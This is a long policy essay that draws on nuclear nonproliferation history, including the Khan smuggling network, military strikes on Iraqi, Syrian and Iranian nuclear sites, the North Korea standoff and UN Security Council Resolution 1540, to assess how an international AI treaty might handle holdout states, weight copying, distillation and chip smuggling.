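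In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a German-registered ship bound for Libya, to the Italian port of Taranto. They removed centrifuge parts made in Malaysia but missed parts from Turkey, and these went on to Tripoli. Libya itself reported them to inspectors the following March.

Libya had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March 2003 over giving up its weapons programmes in return for better relations. It was reluctant to admit how large its nuclear programme was until the seizure of the ship showed that foreign intelligence services had penetrated its supply network. It renounced the programme on 19 December 2003 and gave inspectors the bomb design. The seizure probably sped up the decision, but the earlier talks and the prospect of an end to sanctions had already made it likely.

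In September 2003 the CIA's director, George Tenet, showed Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, evidence of Khan's sales. Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004 and said that no government official had authorised the sales, according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box*. Musharraf pardoned him the next day, but Khan remained under house arrest. In May 2006 Pakistan's foreign ministry declared the matter closed, though American legislators still wanted the United States to question him directly.

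Pakistani officials had many earlier warnings. Another IISS chapter, reposted as *end of aq network* (2009), reports that in 1989 the head of military intelligence told the president that Khan was meeting "suspicious characters" in Dubai. The president then warned Khan to stay clear of the intelligence service. Later governments ordered audits in 1996 and 1998 but took no significant action against his exports. After Musharraf removed him from his laboratory in March 2001, Khan moved the business to Dubai. He reportedly told investigators that every army chief since Zia had known what he was doing.

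Khan and his superiors each had an obvious reason to blame the other. *end of aq network* rejects both the official story of one rogue scientist and the view that he was merely carrying out government orders. The case for official approval is strongest for North Korea, because Pakistan's army wanted North Korean missiles and its aircraft probably carried some of the centrifuges. Pakistan says it paid $210 million in cash for the missiles. The Libyan deal looks much more like a private venture, because most of the parts came from outside Pakistan and deliveries continued after Khan had lost his post and Pakistan had become a close American ally again.

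Whether Pakistan's government approved the exports affects what treaty members can do about them. A government that approved them might respond to threats or offers of aid. If it did not control its own scientists, members would also have to pursue the brokers and workshops.

### How far non-membership was to blame

Much of the network operated in countries that belonged to the NPT. The designs came from the Netherlands, and the IAEA traced Libya's centrifuge equipment to businesses in 13 countries, of which only Pakistan was outside the treaty. The network's customers were also NPT members. Some suppliers broke the law, but others exploited export rules that did not cover what they were selling. Pakistan joining the treaty would not have closed those gaps. The Security Council tried to narrow them in 2004 by requiring every state to adopt export controls.

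Pakistan's position outside the treaty helped create the smuggling organisation. Treaty members could not legally sell Pakistan equipment for an uninspected enrichment plant, so it learned to buy in secret. Fitzpatrick said in 2007 that Pakistan still depended partly on illicit suppliers for this reason, according to Dawn. The NPT's ban on supplying uninspected nuclear programmes also did not apply to Pakistan's own exports. And the IAEA had no right to inspect Kahuta, where an inventory might have revealed the surplus machines. Inspections might also have missed them, since Iran and Libya hid their centrifuge work from the IAEA for years while it inspected their declared facilities.

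India and Israel were also outside the treaty, and neither is known to have run a comparable export business. Being outside the treaty therefore explains why Pakistan needed a smuggling network better than it explains why Khan used it to export. Weak control over his laboratory was probably a more important cause of the exports. Washington's tolerance contributed by leaving the suppliers largely undisturbed, and in the Pervez case Inam ul-Haq, a key figure in the network, slipped out of the United States before agents could arrest him. An AI treaty that tolerated a holdout would therefore need some arrangement covering the holdout's exports as well as its own projects.

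### Copying AI models

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. These are stored in computer files, so a copy costs almost nothing and works as well as the original. The IAEA found that much of the Khan network's sensitive information, including bomb designs, was also in electronic form and therefore easy to pass on. But a buyer with a copied centrifuge drawing still faced years of engineering, whereas copied weights are ready to run.

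A model can take far more computing power to train than to run. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120B in August 2025. The 16 H100s that MIRI would allow outside monitored facilities would need about 25 years to repeat its training at 40 per cent of full speed, but the finished model fits on a single H100. Publication also cannot be undone. The United States shipped Libya's centrifuge parts out of the country in 2004, but no government could collect every copy of a file that people had downloaded around the world. If a holdout published a dangerous model, anyone with enough chips could run it, including people in states that had kept to the treaty.

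Developers can keep weights secret, though employees and hackers may steal them. The closest recent parallel to Khan's time at FDO is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom an American jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files on the company's AI chips and the software that connects them while secretly working with technology companies in China. A buyer of those files would still need factories, as with Khan's drawings, whereas a thief who took the weights of a finished model would skip that stage.

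Distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers, does not require the rival's weights. In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open Alibaba model on a Google model's worked answers to 1,000 questions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The resulting model, s1, beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. Its success came largely from the Alibaba model, which had already been trained with far more computing, and a narrow mathematics test is weak evidence of other abilities. But the last step took so little computing that almost no limit on chips would have prevented it.

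In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it said had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Like Khan's false end-users, the accounts would have hidden buyers whom the seller would have refused. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders cannot easily check its figures or measure how much the copied answers improved the other models.

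### Smuggled chips

Weights are useless without chips to run them. One H100 can run a modest model for a few users, but a holdout would need many more chips to run thousands of copies at once or to train its own system. A country that cannot buy them legally has good reason to smuggle them.

The methods of AI chip smugglers resemble those of Khan's brokers. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, many bound for China. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said others had used straw buyers, falsified paperwork and relabelled chips under an invented brand. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. They alleged the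 group had set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

Court cases cover only the smugglers who get caught. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that about 140,000 advanced AI chips had been smuggled into China the previous year, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Even the lowest figure matters for a treaty, because 10,000 H100s in one place, running at 40 per cent of full speed, would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

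Chip controls would still restrict a holdout that had obtained a dangerous model, because they would limit how many copies it could run. Nobody knows how many copies it would take to do serious harm, so it is unclear how much protection this limit would give. If someone had trained such a model before the treaty took effect, treaty members would also have to keep every copy of its weights from leaking for as long as the treaty lasted.

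## Attacks on nuclear programmes from Iraq to Iran

Iraq, Syria and Iran all belonged to the NPT when other countries attacked their nuclear facilities. Israel, itself a holdout, carried out or joined most of the well-known attacks. No state is known to have damaged a reactor or enrichment plant in India, Pakistan or Israel, although Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991 and missed, as Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Governments that planned to enforce an AI treaty by attacking holdouts would have no successful nuclear precedent.

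### Who gets attacked

The political scientist Fuhrmann, writing before the strikes on Iran, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when one country attacked nuclear facilities or materials in another that had no nuclear weapons. The earliest were Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. Most took place during wars that began for other reasons. For example, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s, and American aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991.

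To find out what prompts such attacks, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had already fought the other country, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation seemed to make little difference.

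That last finding seems to conflict with the case histories, in several of which a government abandoned its plans for exactly those reasons. The difference may arise because Fuhrmann and Kreps count plans that leaders seriously considered as well as attacks they carried out, so a plan dropped out of fear is still in the data. Fear may do little to stop governments from planning an attack but still stop some of them from launching it. In 2020, other researchers reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code and got the same estimate for the effect of past violence. This confirms the calculation but not that the list of cases is complete, and secret plans are easy to miss.

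### Plans that governments dropped

The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had tested a weapon. The options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs, according to Fuhrmann. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would join or tolerate such an attack, but Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the next year argued that a Chinese bomb would hardly change the balance of power, and that an attack might miss some facilities and would only delay the programme. In September 1964, a month before China's first test, President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test than attack it without provocation.

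India considered bombing Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in 1982 and 1984 under Indira Gandhi, and again in 1986–87 under her son Rajiv, each time with Israeli help. Indira Gandhi approved one plan but called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation. They also had reason to fear retaliation, because Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984, and India's main research reactors are beside Mumbai. In December 1988 the two governments signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Both states had rejected the NPT, which does not offer its members this protection.

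Israel escaped for a different reason. Egypt planned to destroy Dimona during the 1967 crisis, but Israel wrecked most of the Egyptian air force on the first morning of the war. None of these decisions depended on who had signed the treaty. Iraq and Syria faced a stronger enemy that had fought them before and did not expect them to retaliate effectively, whereas India expected that Pakistan would. The pattern is also less neat than it looks in hindsight, since a successful Indian raid in 1984 might have kept Pakistan from becoming a nuclear-armed holdout.

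### What the attacks achieved

| Attack | Target | Delay | What the target state did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | French-supplied research reactor in Iraq | Disputed | Began a larger, secret enrichment programme |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Undeclared reactor in Syria, not yet running | No known later attempt | Razed the site and soon shut inspectors out |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | Centrifuges at Natanz in Iran | Estimates run from almost none to two years | Replaced the machines and kept expanding |
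| Strikes of June 2025 | Iran's enrichment plants and other nuclear sites | About six months, by US estimates | Suspended cooperation with inspectors |
| War of 2026 | Mainly Iran's conventional forces, and some nuclear sites | None further, by US estimates in May | Kept inspectors out and debated leaving the NPT |

### The dispute over Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets bombed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor in Iraq that was under IAEA safeguards. Iranian aircraft had slightly damaged it the previous September. The Israeli raid destroyed the reactor, which Iraq never rebuilt, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs".

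Saddam had no nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait in 1990, nine years after the raid. Defenders of the raid argue that a working reactor might have given him one, and that the United States and its allies might then not have dared to drive him out.

The political scientist Dan Reiter disputed this in 2005. He argued that Osirak was badly suited to making plutonium in quantity, and that French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been present to notice any attempt. He cited estimates that Iraq's nuclear programme grew after the raid from about 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000, and from $400 million to $10 billion. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, another political scientist, later studied Iraqi documents and interviewed scientists from the programme. She found that before 1981 Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, without a firm decision or much organisation.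 Saddam ordered a secret weapons programme within months of the raid.

The new programme avoided reactors, which are easy to see and bomb. Its scientists tried several ways of enriching uranium, including electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions and the lighter isotope curves more sharply. Iraq hid this work from the inspectors, who visited its declared sites throughout the 1980s. Braut-Hegghammer concluded that by 1991 the country was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

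Her evidence is good on what Saddam decided and when, but weaker on what he would have decided without the raid, because he was already at war with Iran and had other reasons to want a bomb. A defender of the raid can also argue that it forced Iraq onto a slower route, which had still produced no weapon after ten years. But the programme was cut short mainly because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which nobody could have counted on in 1981. Fuhrmann notes that some facilities survived the bombing in that war, partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. Inspectors found and dismantled much of the programme afterwards. On balance, the raid seems to have removed one reactor and strengthened Saddam's determination to have a bomb.

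### Al-Kibar

Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help and without telling the IAEA. Israel found out and asked the United States to destroy it. President Bush later wrote that the bombing would have been easy, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor but much less sure that it belonged to a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant for separating plutonium. Israel bombed the reactor alone in September 2007.

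The raid probably succeeded. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide what had stood there, and is not known to have tried again. It let inspectors visit the site in 2008 but refused further access. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. By then Syria was descending into civil war, and the Islamic State later seized the area. Nobody can tell how much of the long delay in Syria's programme was due to the raid and how much to the war.

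Fuhrmann suggests that these two raids were feasible because neither Iraq nor Syria was close to a weapon and each programme depended on a single facility, so Israel needed to hit only one building in each country. Iran, by contrast, had spread its programme over half a dozen sites and put some of them underground.

### Stuxnet

The first major attack on those sites was Stuxnet, a computer worm that security firms discovered in 2010. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, though neither has confirmed it. The worm searched for industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery, in an arrangement that matched the equipment at Natanz. There it drove the centrifuge motors well above their normal speed for about 15 minutes and some weeks later slowed them almost to a stop, while hiding the changes from the operators. The centrifuges, which descended from the P-1 design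 that Khan had sold to Iran, broke easily even without sabotage.

IAEA records suggest that Iran took about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz out of service in late 2009 and early 2010. American officials told reporters that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics doubted that it had caused much delay, noting that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. The worm also spread from Natanz to computers in other countries, which is how outsiders came to study it. It had the advantage of killing nobody and leaving Iran unsure for months whether it was under attack, but it worked only until Iranian engineers understood the cause.

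Diplomacy later gained about as much time as sabotage had by the most optimistic estimates, and it kept inspectors in Iran. By American estimates, the 2015 agreement on Iran's programme lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then went far beyond the agreement's limits.

### The strikes of June 2025

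On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States joined on 22 June and bombed Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running. President Trump's administration said they had obliterated the programme. American intelligence agencies estimated a more modest effect, according to anonymous officials cited in The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026). Before the strikes, the agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards, they thought it would need nine months to a year. Both estimates count from a decision to build, and nobody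 had shown that Iran had started. The strikes therefore added about six months to the time Iran would need, whenever it might choose to start.

The gain was small because much of the enrichment work had already been done. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Reaching that level takes about 99 per cent of the separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort, needed to reach the 90 per cent typical of a bomb. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon, and Iran's stock contained about 264 kilograms, enough for ten. About half of the stock was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. A government that still has the material needs only a small enrichment plant, which is much easier to hide than the halls at Natanz.

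Israel also killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN inspector quoted by The Straits Times, thinks their deaths have made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. He said that "knowledge can't be bombed" but that know-how can be destroyed. If he is right, the intelligence agencies may have underestimated the delay.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first strikes. The opening attacks killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American officials gave the nuclear programme as a main reason for the war, but American forces mainly attacked missiles, arms factories and Iran's leaders. Israel hit several nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in late March. By early May the intelligence estimate of nine months to a year had not changed. Few large nuclear targets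 remained that aircraft could destroy, and the uranium was probably too deep for American bombs to reach. According to The Straits Times, officials had considered sending troops into the Isfahan tunnels to fetch it.

Fuhrmann had warned more than a decade earlier that Iran might respond to an attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz. In 2026 Iran restricted traffic there, blocking about a fifth of the world's oil supply. The two sides agreed a truce on 7 April and signed a memorandum on ending the war in June. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, then expected inspections to go ahead. But the fighting resumed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that American intelligence analysts judged in July that the strikes were unlikely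 to soften Iran's position. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported that American aircraft were still hitting Iranian missile sites in mid-November.

### What inspectors can no longer see

Inspectors regularly measured Iran's stock of enriched uranium until June 2025, but have not been able to since. An IAEA report of 13 November 2026, described in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, states that the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared nuclear material. Since February inspectors have done on-site work only at Bushehr, a power station that runs on Russian fuel and was never the main worry. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) adds that the agency has never been able to inspect a fourth enrichment plant,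 at Isfahan, which Iran told it about just before the 2025 war.

Asharq Al-Awsat reported in November that Grossi had said in October he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities. This is mildly reassuring, though a state that wanted a bomb would have good reason to leave those sites alone and work somewhere else.

Iran has set conditions for letting inspectors back. In September its ambassador to the IAEA said that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites materially impossible, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA board voted 23 to 3 that month to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China among those opposed. Iranian officials have since said that the war must end permanently first. Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's nuclear programme, also wants the IAEA to condemn the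 attacks. In Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026), he says Iran put its plants underground because of thirty years of attacks on them, not for secrecy. His explanation is self-serving, but a government that had studied Osirak could be expected to bury its plants. Bombing a programme gives its owner a reason to hide the next one, and usually makes it harder for inspectors to find.

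### Whether Iran will leave the treaty

In the spring of 2026, members of Iran's parliament introduced an urgent bill to leave the NPT. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that the bill would also repeal the law that put the 2015 agreement into effect and support nuclear cooperation with friendly states. Its supporters cite Article X and argue that the attacks are the kind of extraordinary event it covers. Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for the parliament's national security committee, complained that membership had not protected Iran from attack by nuclear powers. He also said that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons had not changed.

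By November the debate had widened from the treaty to nuclear doctrine, as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, called for Iran to review its defence doctrine and consider withdrawing from the treaty, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы*. The foreign ministry confirmed that this was being discussed but said that Iran remained a party. The Kremlin, which usually defends Iran at the IAEA, does not want it to leave.

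The threat may be partly a bargaining tactic, since Iran has made it before and has kept the bills waiting for months. If it left, Iran could also no longer argue that it is a law-abiding member under attack. But if Iran withdraws, two rounds of bombing will have helped turn a member that inspectors had a right to visit into a holdout with an unknown quantity of nearly bomb-grade uranium and more reason to use it.

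### Why nobody attacked North Korea

North Korea is the only state that joined the NPT and went on to test nuclear weapons, and no one has bombed its nuclear sites. The United States came close to doing so in 1994. IAEA inspectors had found irregularities in North Korea's plutonium accounts, and that spring the country began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs. William Perry, the defence secretary, had the Pentagon prepare a strike on the site. He later said that the administration had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

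The strike looked feasible, but it might have started an intolerably destructive war. Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders estimated that a war would cause about half a million American and South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days, in addition to civilian deaths. South Korea's president objected strongly. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and persuaded Kim Il-sung to agree to a freeze. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea stopped its reactor and its plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

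The freeze on plutonium held for eight years, longer than any delay that can safely be credited to an air raid. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, for which Khan had supplied the centrifuges. North Korea restarted its reactor, announced its withdrawal from the NPT and, in 2006, tested a bomb. Each later step made an attack more dangerous. When the Trump administration discussed a limited strike in 2017, North Korea was testing missiles that could reach the American mainland, and that September it exploded what was probably a hydrogen bomb. A law it passed in 2022 calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks its command system. North Korea now has about 60 warheads, some of them presumably hidden or mobile, and an attacker would have to be confident of finding nearly all of them.

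North Korea was too dangerous to attack even before it had a bomb, because it could destroy much of Seoul with conventional artillery. Nuclear weapons extended that danger to Japan and the United States. Governments have occasionally considered attacking states that already had the bomb, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969, but none has carried out a campaign to disarm one. States that rely on force as the last resort against a weapons programme have to attack before the target can retaliate, when the evidence about the target's intentions is weakest.

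### When the law allows a first strike

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another. Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read those words literally, so that a state must wait until an attack has begun. Others think the Charter kept an older right to act when an attack is imminent, and they usually trace the limits of that right to the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer.

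In 1837 the ship *Caroline* was carrying supplies to rebels in British-ruled Canada. British forces crossed the Niagara River at night, seized it on the American side, set it on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died. Britain claimed self-defence. In 1841 the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain would have to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its men had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Britain accepted the standard but maintained that the raid had met it.

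An attack on an unfinished weapons programme can hardly pass Webster's test, because the weapon does not yet exist. Israel argued that it had to bomb the Osirak reactor before it started up, because bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. This argument depends on whether the chance to prevent an attack is about to disappear, rather than on whether an attack is about to happen. The United States argued more generally in its 2002 national security strategy that terrorism and weapons of mass destruction required a broader idea of imminence. Most governments and international lawyers reject this kind of preventive self-defence. If a state may attack because of what a rival might do in several years, almost any state with a feared enemy has a legal excuse for war, and the enemy has the same excuse for striking first. In 2004 a panel of senior diplomats and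 former officials advising the UN Secretary-General accepted self-defence against an imminent attack, but said that a state worried about a more distant danger should take its case to the Security Council.

The Council had already dealt with one such case. On 19 June 1981 it unanimously adopted Resolution 487, with even the United States in favour, condemning Israel's raid on Osirak as a clear violation of the Charter. The resolution called the attack a serious threat to the entire IAEA safeguards system, affirmed Iraq's right to peaceful nuclear development and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also asked Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. But it imposed no sanctions, and Israel neither compensated Iraq nor accepted the safeguards.

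Later reactions were milder. Few governments condemned the al-Kibar raid, and Syria was reluctant to explain what Israel had destroyed. After the June 2025 strikes, the United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. The Arms Control Association calls those strikes illegal. Its case is stronger under the *Caroline* test, because American intelligence agencies and the IAEA both held that Iran had stopped work on a warhead in 2003. Israel's best legal argument may be that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran because the two had fired missiles at each other in 2024, which would make its June 2025 attack a new stage of an existing war. Critics answer that those exchanges had ended months earlier.

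Article 56 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids most attacks on nuclear power stations that could release radioactive material and cause severe civilian losses. It does not mention research reactors or enrichment plants, and neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol.

These rules apply whether or not the target has signed the NPT. A government that attacked a holdout would have to meet the same test of self-defence as one that attacked a member. Its political case would be weaker, because it could not accuse the holdout of breaking the treaty.

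## Security Council orders that bind every state

A government that fears a distant danger can take its case to the UN Security Council, which can order a state to do what it has refused to agree to. The Council has used this power against individual countries, including North Korea and Iran, and since 2001 it has occasionally used it to make rules for every state.

### Where the power comes from

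By joining the UN, a state agrees in Article 25 of the United Nations Charter to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. A holdout that rejected an AI treaty would still have made that promise. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter, which sets out three steps:

1. Under Article 39, the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
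2. Under Article 41, it can order measures short of force, such as stopping trade, cutting communications or breaking off diplomatic relations.
3. Under Article 42, it can turn to military action if it considers those measures inadequate.

The Charter provides for members to place troops at the Council's disposal, but no government ever signed the necessary agreement. The Council instead authorises willing states to fight, as it did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Article 2 normally bars the UN from intervening in a country's domestic affairs but makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

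UN members must obey when the Security Council "decides" something, but they may refuse when it "calls upon" them to act. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Council called upon every state outside the NPT to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state and to follow the treaty's terms in the meantime. India, Pakistan and Israel did neither, and broke no law by refusing.

The Council has fifteen members. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two years each. A decision needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it, though by long practice an abstention does not block it. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council only recommends a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. That rule does not apply to orders under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto an order against itself.

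### Resolution 1540

The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, less than three months after A.Q. Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology. The text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, states that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security. It then places three main duties on all states:

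- They must not support any non-state actor that tries to obtain or use such weapons.
- They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, move or use the weapons, or to help or finance anyone who does.
- They must control the weapons and related materials through accounting, physical protection, border policing and export rules, including checks on the final user.

A footnote to the resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation not acting under the lawful authority of any state. The existing treaties dealt mainly with governments, so the resolution filled a gap. It did not call on any government to give up weapons. In the debate six days before the vote, South Africa's delegate complained that the draft ignored the danger from states, according to the United Nations' record, *Concerns over Draft’s Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement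 with Intent*.

About fifty countries spoke in that debate, but the five permanent members had negotiated the draft among themselves before showing it to the elected ten, as Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes. China succeeded in removing a reference to interdiction, the stopping of suspect shipments. The British delegate assured the meeting that the text did not authorise enforcement in another country's territory, which would need a new decision.

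### Why India and Pakistan could live with it

Pakistan had an elected seat on the Council in 2004 and voted for the resolution after the sponsors had revised it three times. Pakistan's ambassador, Akram (2004), explained in *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that the resolution obliged no state to join a treaty and that the word "henceforth" limited it to later events. This excluded Khan's past sales, though Akram did not say so. He added that Pakistan would accept no demand for access to its nuclear facilities, "much less inspections".

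India was not on the Council but sent it a letter the day before the vote. In *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, Nambiar (2004) broadly supported the draft as a continuation of India's own efforts to keep such weapons from terrorists. He also warned that India would accept no obligations from treaties it had not signed.

India and Pakistan kept their arsenals, but the Council's resolution gave them a legal duty to control their exports, which the NPT could not impose on holdouts. Pakistan passed an export control law in September 2004, and India passed a law against trafficking in weapons of mass destruction in 2005. The resolution was one reason for these laws, but Pakistan was also under pressure over Khan, and India wanted American nuclear trade.

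### What the reviews found

Each state reports on its progress to a committee of Council members, with the first report due within six months. A small group of experts helps the committee, which visits a country only if invited. The resolution sets no penalty for failing to report. By the committee's 2016 review, twelve years after the vote, all but 17 UN members had sent a first report.

Akram had welcomed a clause limiting the committee's life to two years. The Council has extended it repeatedly, most recently until November 2032 under Resolution 2663 of 2022. In that resolution, the Council asked for more attention to enforcement, the financing of proliferation, securing materials, and export and trans-shipment controls, which are most of what the original resolution required. The next full review is due before December 2027.

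The reports mainly show which laws a country has, which is weak evidence that officials enforce them. No one can tell how many sales the resolution has prevented. Its clearest achievement is that fewer countries now let smugglers operate legally.

### The Council as a legislature

The international lawyer Stefan Talmon, in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), treats a resolution as legislation when its duties are general and abstract and cover an unlimited number of cases. Such duties usually have no end date. Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, counts as legislation because it required states to freeze the money of anyone who commits or assists terrorist acts. Resolution 1390 does not, because it named Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida and the Taliban as the targets of its freeze. By Talmon's count the Council had legislated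 four times by 2005, in Resolutions 1373 and 1540 and in two others that temporarily shielded some personnel on UN missions from the International Criminal Court.

*The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik 2005) points out that before 2001 the Council had set up war crimes tribunals and drawn a border, but each time in response to a particular conflict. Resolution 1373, adopted that year, was not limited to a particular conflict. Several of its rules were almost identical to those of a treaty on terrorist financing that had not yet taken effect. The Council thus imposed those rules on states that had not ratified the treaty. Members of an AI treaty would want it to do the same to holdouts.

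Talmon notes that delegates from 37 states discussed Resolution 1373 in January 2002 and none complained that the Council was making law. That complaint came later, over Resolution 1540. India's delegate said the Charter had not given the Council a legislative role, and Egypt's said the Council had no legislative authority. The objection has some historical basis, since the Charter's drafters were thinking of particular wars and crises. But Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace", and Article 41 gives only examples of the measures the Council may take. Philippine and Brazilian delegates, among others, accepted that terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction were an urgent problem that existing treaties did not cover.

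Akram objected on grounds of consent. He argued that fifteen states do not represent the world, and that the Council could never enforce disarmament on five members who could veto the attempt. UN members agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, which answers the narrow legal point about consent. It does not answer the complaint about fairness, because the permanent members can write rules for everybody else and block any attempt to apply them to themselves.

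A government that considers an order unlawful has few places to challenge it. Talmon quotes the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's judgment that the Council is not above the law, but no court automatically reviews the Council's decisions. Obeying slowly or only formally is easier than challenging the order.

### Orders aimed at one state

The Council has gone much further against individual countries. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later, in Resolution 1718, the Council ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons and banned other states from selling it heavy arms, luxury goods and anything useful for nuclear weapons or missiles. North Korea tested five more devices by September 2017. The Council responded by banning its exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capping its oil imports. According to South Korea's trade promotion agency, North Korea's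 exports fell by about 86 per cent in 2018. The sanctions hurt the economy and made the nuclear programme more expensive, but they did not stop the programme.

Russia and China then withdrew their support. In May 2022 they vetoed new sanctions after a series of North Korean missile tests. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that investigated violations, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining. The panel, which had been looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, closed a month later. The sanctions remain legally binding, because ending them would take a new resolution that other permanent members could veto. But the UN no longer has a panel to investigate who breaks them. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team.

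A monitoring body whose mandate expires every year gives each permanent member a yearly chance to close it. An AI order could avoid this by giving its inspectors a mandate with no end date, though a permanent member that expected trouble might then refuse to vote for the order.

In July 2006, the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. It imposed sanctions that December and tightened them until 2010. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges when the sanctions began and about 19,000 by 2015. Sanctions helped bring Iran to that year's nuclear agreement, but much of the economic damage came from American and European sanctions on oil and banking, which the Council had not ordered.

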